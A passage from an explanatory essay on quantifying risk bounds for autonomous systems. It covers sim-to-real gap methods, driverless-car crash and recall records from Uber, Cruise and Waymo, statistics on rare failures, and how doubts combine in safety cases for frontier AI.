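A more formal approach bounds the distance between simulated and real trajectories, then requires a larger safety margin in simulation. If a simulated car stays at least 4 metres from a parked lorry, and the real car is never more than 1 metre from its simulated position, the real car stays at least 3 metres from the lorry.

Comparing two cars' positions at the same moment can exaggerate the difference between their trajectories when one car just sets off slightly later. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) uses a distance that allows for this. The method stretches or compresses the timeline of one trajectory to match the other, then takes the larger of the maximum time shift and the maximum remaining difference in position. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest value that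 any such adjustment of the timeline can give. If two trajectories are close by this measure and one satisfies a requirement in temporal logic, the other satisfies a slightly looser version of it.

Fremont and colleagues calculated this distance for the four track runs with accurate GPS records. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart, in metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 apart. The largest simulated clearance among the seven cases was 5.95 metres, so subtracting even 5 metres leaves less than 1 metre, well below the limit of 2.5 metres.

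Random variation means that no fixed distance may hold for every run. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore combine two probabilities:

1. Engineers show that simulated runs keep a clearance of at least c, except with probability a.
2. They run the simulator and the real system on the same inputs and use conformal prediction to find a distance d that a new pair of trajectories stays within, except with probability b.
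3. The real system then keeps a clearance of at least c − d, except with probability at most a + b.

Suppose 99% of simulated runs keep 4 metres from an obstacle, and in 95% of pairs of simulated and real runs, the two stay within 1.2 metres of each other. Then at least 94% of real runs keep 2.8 metres from the obstacle. The figure falls from 99% to 94% because the engineers have no limit on the gap in the other 5% of pairs, and must assume that all of those real runs could be unsafe. As with any conformal margin, a limit of one in a million takes about a million pairs. Each pair includes a physical run, so transferring such a bound from a simulator to a car takes a similar number of physical runs to testing the car directly.

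The track results show how large the correction can be. For each of the 23 runs, the shortfall is the simulated clearance minus the real one. With 23 runs and a 5% limit, the conformal margin is the largest shortfall, 3.91 metres. A case would then need a simulated clearance of at least 6.41 metres to pass, and none of the seven cases tested had that much. The calculation is only an illustration, because the runs repeat these hand-picked cases and so are not exchangeable with new ones.

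### What a usable bound on the gap requires

Using one distance for all conditions is often wasteful. A simulator may be accurate when a robot drives straight but poor when it turns sharply, and the distance has to be large enough to cover the turn. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) instead calculate a gap that depends on the robot's state and the command it receives. They started from an earlier controller whose gap function assumed that the simulator had no randomness. In a simulator with random variation, a robot using that controller hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs.

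Sangeerth and colleagues' method samples states across the robot's whole range and simulates each command many times from each state. To extend the result to the states in between, it assumes a limit on how quickly the behaviour can change from one state to the next, and it also needs a limit on the random variation. For a wheeled robot with two position coordinates and a heading, halving the distance between samples requires eight times as many samples. The method bounds the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which the researchers assume is close to reality. A bound for the physical robot would need the same measurements on hardware.

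*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between simulation and reality for a four-legged robot and adds it to the simulator as random disturbances. Engineers can then test the controller in this less predictable simulator.

Whichever method they use, engineers have to draw the paired cases at random from the conditions the agent will meet. Cases that are easy to stage on a track, with dry roads, one pedestrian and known positions, also tend to be easy to simulate. A new software version can also change the gap between simulated and physical results, since it may react differently to the same flaw in the simulated images.

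The distance in Qin and colleagues' main theorem holds for the particular distribution of inputs used in the comparison. They also define a version that covers every input in a given set. To estimate it, engineers test a grid of inputs and assume that the distance changes only gradually between grid points. That assumption can fail for a driving system, because if a pedestrian arrives slightly later, the car may go first instead of giving way. Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool that searches for the inputs on which two systems differ most, but the largest difference it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

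The bound doesn't cover inputs outside the tested set. Comparing a simulation with a physical trial of one dummy on a dry track doesn't measure how far simulated and real results differ in rain or with two pedestrians. Engineers also can't stage a case that nobody has thought of, so some failures appear only on public roads.

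## What driverless-car crashes and fleet records revealed

When a company finds a safety defect in its driverless cars, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The fix is usually a software update rather than a garage repair. The report describes the defect, the events that exposed it and the fix, so readers can often work out which assumption about the world was wrong. The companies write these reports themselves, so phrases such as "exceptionally rare" are their own judgements. The earliest fatal case has a more independent source.

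### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route.

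Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no such goal, so the software could predict their crossing only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions.

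The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
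| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. By the end of that second, the hardest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

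The car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then the sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

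This affects any risk bound for a supervised car. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and the operator misses 1% of these mistakes, for a calculated rate of one crash in a million miles. If operators who have sat through weeks of uneventful driving miss 30%, the actual rate is 30 times as high. Better software may also make operators less attentive, so an engineer can't measure the two rates separately and assume that operators will keep missing the same share of mistakes.

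After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The company also restored the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which it had switched off.

### One collision in 123,560 left turns

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its left turn. The other driver instead left the lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear. Police considered the other driver most at fault.

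Cruise stopped its cars from making these left turns and shrank the area they drove in. On July 6 it installed new software on all 80 affected cars, and then gradually reintroduced the turns. It reported one such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

The best single estimate is therefore one in 123,560, but a single event leaves a lot of uncertainty. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one event or none:

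(1 − p)^123,560 + 123,560 × p × (1 − p)^123,559 = 0.05.

This gives p ≈ 4.74/123,560, or about 1 in 26,000. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 such turns a day would have one of these collisions about every 26 days, which is still compatible with Cruise's record.

The formula assumes that the number of turns was fixed in advance. Cruise stopped the turns because of the crash, so its count probably ended there. If a count ends at the first failure, the correct bound is about 1 in 41,000, the same as for 123,560 turns without a failure. The bound of 1 in 26,000 is therefore somewhat cautious.

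A bigger problem is how Cruise defined the event. It counted collisions like the one it had just had, and adding details to a definition after a crash can make the event look as rare as one likes. A count of all collisions during left turns might be higher. The cars may also have used several versions of the software during these turns, since the release in the car that crashed dated only from May 13. If 20,000 of the turns used that release, the bound for it would be about 1 in 4,200. The rate could also be higher in a city where more drivers speed through turning lanes, even with no change to the car.

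### A hidden bus front and a misread collision

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint, and as it pulled out of a stop in front of the car, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software still predicted that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

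Cruise's cars met buses like this every day. In *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the company wrote that its cars had driven more than 1 million miles without a driver and had no other collisions related to this issue. One event in a million miles gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about one in 210,000 miles. But a software release on January 12 introduced the fault, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before then don't show how often it causes collisions. If a fifth of the miles came after the release, the bound would be one in 42,000 miles.

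Cruise updated all 300 affected cars within two days. It then ran extensive simulations and found that similar collisions were extremely unlikely even in very similar conditions, because the crash had required a particular combination of positions, speed and timing. That may well be correct, but the simulations varied the conditions around a known failure, so they couldn't show how many other faults remained.

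Cruise's most serious incident happened on October 2, 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, who was on the ground. Its software is designed to choose what the car does after a collision based partly on where the impact was. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward, when the car should have stayed still.

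After three weeks of reviewing old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that this kind of collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide, but it is far more useful than "exceptionally rare". A fleet that drove 270 million miles would have about 27 such collisions at the higher rate and about three at the lower.

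The crash fits the higher rate better. If Cruise's fleet had driven 5 million miles by then, for instance, the chance of at least one such collision would have been 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, but only 5% at one per 100 million. This comparison is weak evidence because a crash prompted Cruise to make the estimate.

Cruise paused all driverless operation on October 26 and recalled the software in 950 units. It also wrote an update that it said would have kept the car in place.

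### Two cars and the same towed truck

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight in a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Both collisions were at low speed and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the vehicle towing it. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so cars may have had the fault for up to 21 months before anyone noticed. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between December 20 and January 12.

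Waymo judged the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles to be exceptionally low. But the two collisions in Phoenix were not independent. Both cars ran the same program, so the second was likely to make the same mistake when it met the same pickup. A second human driver, with different eyesight, habits and reactions, might have steered around it. If the collisions had been independent, a second one so soon would have been very unlikely. For example, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day and has one such collision per 10 million miles would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of another within ten minutes of the first.

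The usual formulas treat every mile as a separate trial, so they understate the bound when failures come in groups. Suppose each dangerous situation causes two collisions. After n miles without a collision, the 95% bound on the rate of such situations is still 3/n, but the bound on the collision rate is 6/n. If seven cars fail in the same place each time, the collision bound is 21/n. Once failures have occurred, groups of two make the standard error about 1.4 times what the usual formula gives, and groups of seven make it about 2.6 times. An analyst can avoid most of this error by counting situations instead of cars.

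Sharing a program also has a large advantage, which Cruise stressed after the bus crash. One update can correct the same mistake in every car, while human drivers mostly have to learn separately.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

An update can also give every car a new fault. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no trouble with school buses until a release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights went off, because the software had wrongly determined that the car was in the way.

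Waymo began using the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event was on September 22. The company knows of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions. It corrected the software on all 3,067 cars by November 17. Both the feature and the new prediction method may have looked sound when tested separately, and no number of miles driven with the earlier software could have shown how they would work together.

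In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads. On faster roads, its cars could slow down but fail to stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim measure, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. It was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

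Waymo found it harder to fix how its cars handled road works on freeways. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first part of this history. On April 11 one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 there were five such events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16, and returned to the freeways on June 25. By June 29 all its driverless cars had the update.

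*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6, based on the new recall documents. On November 6, Waymo changed its software again to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 9, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The next day, a car drove onto the shoulder to try to get past police who were holding back traffic.

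California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane events caused a collision or injury. The recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and at the end of November Waymo still had no permanent fix. A separate recall filed at the same time concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed.

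Three days without an event after the November 6 change would have been little evidence that it worked. Eight events in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so even if the change had no effect, there was roughly a 50% chance of going three days without one. It would take about four weeks without an event to show with 95% confidence that an update had at least halved this rate, and longer if events come in groups, as they did on April 19 and May 18.

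Several of these companies' first responses were to avoid the situation rather than improve how the car handled it. Cruise stopped making left turns, and Waymo kept its cars out of bad weather and off freeways. Avoidance is a sensible way to reduce risk quickly because it doesn't require estimating how well new software will work. But it changes the mix of driving, so a failure rate measured under the restrictions no longer applies once the cars resume left turns or freeway trips.

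### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculated that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 82% fewer, as Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports.

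Together, these two figures imply about 185 crashes (roughly 0.7 per million miles), where the human rate would give about 1,026 (roughly 3.8 per million miles). If the human rate is exact and the crashes are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 84%. The main uncertainty is therefore in how Waymo estimated the 1,026.

That number comes from a human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, describes the method:

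1. Researchers take police-reported crashes from state records, along with the number of miles that vehicles travelled.
2. They match both to the types of vehicle, types of road and places in which Waymo operates.
3. They divide crashes by miles to get the human rate.
4. They compare it with Waymo's rate, using the crashes in NHTSA's reporting system and the mileage that Waymo publishes.

Matching the places is important because crash rates vary within a city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If driverless taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, they should be compared with the 4.8 that human drivers would average with the same mix of driving. Using 2.8 would make the taxis look worse than they are. Waymo publishes data for a "dynamic" benchmark that makes this kind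 of adjustment (Waymo, 2025).

The comparison counts crashes that a car was involved in, whoever caused them, so when a human driver runs into a stopped Waymo car, the crash counts toward Waymo's total.

Critics dispute how comparable crash data are for driverless cars and human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, argues that the driverless data are much harder to sort through. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, while driverless-car companies must report their own crashes to NHTSA. This could make Waymo look worse, but differences in how people record injuries could also make it look better. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but says they need qualifying because of the method.

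Waymo also analyses its own record, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, is a useful check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between this result and Waymo's own figure of 82%, but the studies covered different mileages and may have counted different kinds of crash.

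The average also hides differences between cities. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the insurers' study. Waymo left out the comparison for Atlanta in an earlier version of its safety page because its cars had driven too few miles there.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of the reduction than on whether there was one. To cancel an 82% reduction, the human benchmark would have to be more than five times the true rate, and the criticism gives no reason to expect an error that large. It is less clear how far the result extends. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads mapped beforehand, so the figures can't show how the cars would do on an unmapped country road. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the reduction would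 be smaller compared with a sober, attentive driver.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, a distance just short of their minimum of 275 million miles without a death. The table shows the upper bound for different numbers of deaths.

| Deaths in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
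|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |

So even with no deaths, the bound would be slightly above the human rate. A fleet that was 80% safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death over this distance, which would push the bound well above the human rate. Most of Waymo's driving has also been in cities, where deaths per mile are probably lower than the national average, so a fair test would need more miles.

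Crashes with serious injuries are more common than deaths and give a clearer result. Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in more than 220 million miles to March 2026, according to Quartz. By September the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes (CarScoops, 2026). A lower death rate is therefore likely, but inferring it assumes that Waymo's serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers. Waymo's may be less deadly if they happen at lower speeds, but driverless cars can also harm people in ways that human drivers seldom do, such as pulling over with a pedestrian in front of the car.

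Results for smaller groups are also less certain than they look. One version of Waymo's safety page gives a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, or 87 fewer. That implies Waymo's cars had only six or seven such crashes, so the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 97%.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous situation

California's regulator didn't dispute Waymo's average. According to Rivers, it imposed the freeway ban on Waymo because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where people were working.

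Waymo's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, and at its average crash rate, the fleet would have about 15 injury crashes in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. In those 40 days, its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. If one entry in ten led to an injury crash, that would add about one crash and lower the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers only from 82% to about 81%. But for a road crew, a 10% chance of an injury each time a car entered the closed lanes would be intolerable.

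None of the 11 entries ended in a collision, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. The 12 school-bus citations are missing from the injury figures for the same reason. The lack of collisions isn't reassuring, because 11 entries are so few that the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in up to 24% of entries.

A fleet's average can therefore be good even if the cars handle some situation very badly, as long as the situation is rare or they have been lucky in it. Companies can find such problems more easily by counting rule violations and near misses separately for each kind of situation. But they have to know which situations to list, and before December 2023 probably nobody had a category for pickups towed backwards at an angle.

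### Wrong predictions and wrong bounds

Most of these failures were errors in the cars' predictions. Uber's software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and Cruise's predicted that a car in a turning lane would turn. A risk bound limits how often such errors, taken together, lead to harm. A bound of one collision in 50,000 left turns allows for some wrong predictions, and Cruise's single collision in 123,560 turns would not have contradicted it. The recall reports on the Cruise and Waymo collisions cite no earlier bound that the crashes exceeded.

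One crash can be strong evidence against a low enough bound. If Cruise had claimed a rate of at most one such collision per 10 million turns, and that claim were true, the chance of seeing one within 123,560 turns would have been at most 1.2%.

The cases show how a calculated risk bound could have been too low. If engineers build the same wrong assumption into the simulator and the car, the simulator can't reveal it. In a simulated city where every car in a right-turn lane turns right, Cruise's car would have passed any number of left-turn tests. The bus and school-bus cases show that a single update can invalidate a bound based on past miles. The towed pickup shows that a confidence calculation can fail because it treats cars with the same software as independent.

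Of these cases, Waymo's summer freeway update comes closest to a failed prediction about safety. Waymo judged its cars ready to return to the freeways in June, but they entered closed lanes at least 11 times in the autumn. The recall report for that update gave no expected rate of further events, so no one can say how far off the judgement was. Cruise did publish a number for the dragging fault, but it had already paused its driverless fleet and planned to install the new software before those cars drove again, so later driving could not test the number.

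Recall files are also a poor sample for judging bounds in general, because they record only cases in which something went wrong. To find out how often bounds fail, researchers would need companies to publish them before deployment, along with the software version and driving conditions they apply to. Researchers could then compare the bounds with what happened on the road.

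## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Engineers at Cruise and Waymo learned only after collisions that their software mispredicted how turning cars and towed pickups would move. Engineers can't correct an error they don't know about, but they can estimate the probability that a serious one exists and include that estimate in the bound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for this. The paper is about global catastrophes, such as a disaster caused by a physics experiment, but the formula works for any calculated risk.

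### A formula for flawed arguments

Let X be the failure, and let A be the statement that the argument behind the bound is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability of failure is the probability of failing with a sound argument plus the probability of failing with a flawed one:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only part of the formula that a calculated bound provides.

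Suppose a company calculates a failure rate of one in a million per mission. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the failure rate would then be one in a thousand. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. This is 11 times the company's figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

Refining the calculation can't bring this total below 1 in 100,000, even if the company proves that failure is impossible in the model. To lower the total further, the company has to make a flaw in the model less likely, for example by checking the model against physical trials, or less dangerous, for example by adding a separate emergency brake.

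The correction is small when the calculated rate is high. For example, if the calculated rate is 1% and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the rate is really 5%, the total is 1.04%. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated probability is extremely low, practically any other value is higher.

The total is also an average of two very different outcomes. Over a million missions, there will be about one failure if the model is right and about a thousand if it is wrong. The total implies about 11, a number the company is unlikely to see.

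Every model leaves something out, so "wrong" needs a definition. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant quantity as precisely as the decision requires. They look separately at an argument's theory, model and calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

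Long arguments have more places for such mistakes. An influential safety analysis for RHIC, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After RHIC had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw that the experts had missed. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. The corrected risk estimate was even lower than the original.

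### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Civil aircraft must have no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't show that software is this reliable.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail in one of a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take more than a million years if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

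Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is 50%. The chance that it will run for another billion hours without failing is about one in a million.

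A good development method is another kind of evidence. If a method has produced reliable enough software in all of n past projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being reliable enough too. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance that the method fails this time. A mathematical proof is also evidence, but it can contain mistakes, and even a correct one applies only to a formal description of the software and its surroundings. If that description leaves out a glass door, for example, the proof doesn't account for it.

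Aircraft designers get very reliable hardware by duplicating parts that fail independently. Software designers can try the same approach by having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two of the three versions would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, the calculated rate is more than 300 times too low, and a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal this. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

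Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit the problem and find their basic message still valid. Cheap computing now allows enormous simulated tests, but the main doubt is then whether the test set-up can be trusted. They stress that they never proposed one numerical limit for all software, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. An assessor could use such data to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed.

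### The worst prior that fits what an assessor knows

Assessors can test less if they already have good reasons to expect the system to be safe. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues used it to estimate the underwater vehicle's probability of catastrophic failure.

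*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem of showing that driverless cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before the road tests that the cars are at least 100 times safer than that. The worst prior then gives a 90% probability that the cars are exactly 100 times safer and a 10% probability that they are slightly worse than human drivers. Much worse cars would be less of a problem, because they would be more likely to cause a death during the test and so be detected.

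After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation is as follows. The safer cars had a 99.2% chance of such a record, and the cars just worse than human drivers had a 47% chance. The probability that the cars meet the human rate is therefore

(0.9 × 0.992) / (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles to reach 95%, but their 95% is a confidence level, while the 95% here is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. No amount of driving can support a bound below the original target of 100 times safer, because the assessor has not said how likely lower rates are.

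One death greatly increases the mileage needed. After one death, the assessor with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The figure is so high because of a second assumption, that no car can have a death rate below one in 10^15 miles. The worst prior now puts the 90% probability on cars at this minimum, which would almost never cause a death, so a death is strong evidence against them. With a minimum of one in 10^12 miles, the same formula would give 2.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues chose the minimum for illustration, so the exact mileage shouldn't carry much weight.

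They suggest that prior confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. But they concede that nobody has worked out how to justify a prior strong enough for the safety levels people want.

The method is conservative about the prior, but not about the statistical model or the data. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that naive attempts to be conservative can lead to over-optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that decides when to intervene in a car's driving and can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who takes the type of mistake into account may need about ten trillion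 more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it would ask for.

Salako and Muhammad also calculated what happens if the assessor doubts that the monitor's decisions are independent. Correct decisions raise the worst-case confidence at first, but after enough of them it falls, eventually to zero, because a long run without failures could also mean that conditions stayed easy. A record from one dry summer could therefore become less convincing as it gets longer, unless the assessor can show that the conditions varied.

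### How doubts combine in a safety case

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are considering using safety cases to justify releasing their models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied how doubts about the steps of such an argument affect confidence in its conclusion.

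Their example is part of an argument about cyberattacks. It concludes that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three claims, to which Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities for illustration:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 |
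| The company takes the model offline within one more day | 0.8 |

If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. A more cautious method adds the probabilities that each claim is false, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, and subtracts the total from 1 to get 0.3. The true probability is at least 0.3 and at most 0.6, the probability of the least likely claim, however the claims are related. Independence is doubtful here, because the same staff and budget may support all three tasks.

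The argument also needs four supporting assumptions, for example that the evidence is relevant to the claims. With these included, multiplying gives 0.2, and subtracting gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. To reach 95% confidence in the whole argument, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%, which they expect to be extremely difficult. A full safety case has many more parts. With 50 independent parts at 99.3% each, confidence would fall to 70%.

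These methods also give a developer's case a lower score if it spells out an assumption that a rival leaves unstated. Barrett and colleagues note this problem and report that the methods' creators advise caution with the absolute figures. Comparisons within one case are more useful. Raising the weakest claim in the example above from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the product from 0.43 to 0.65, while making the second claim certain would increase it only to 0.48.

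An assessor can use the formula for flawed arguments to account for the remaining doubt. Suppose confidence in a safety case is 95%, and the chance of serious harm is 1% if the argument fails. The total risk is then at least 1 in 2,000, however low the risk is if the argument holds.

Barrett and colleagues tried having language models play a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities of individual claims, and repeated the exercise ten times. Repetition makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the panel can still give the same wrong answer each time. They also recommend that outsiders search the argument for flaws, since people who build a safety case want it to succeed. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

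### Where the 1% comes from

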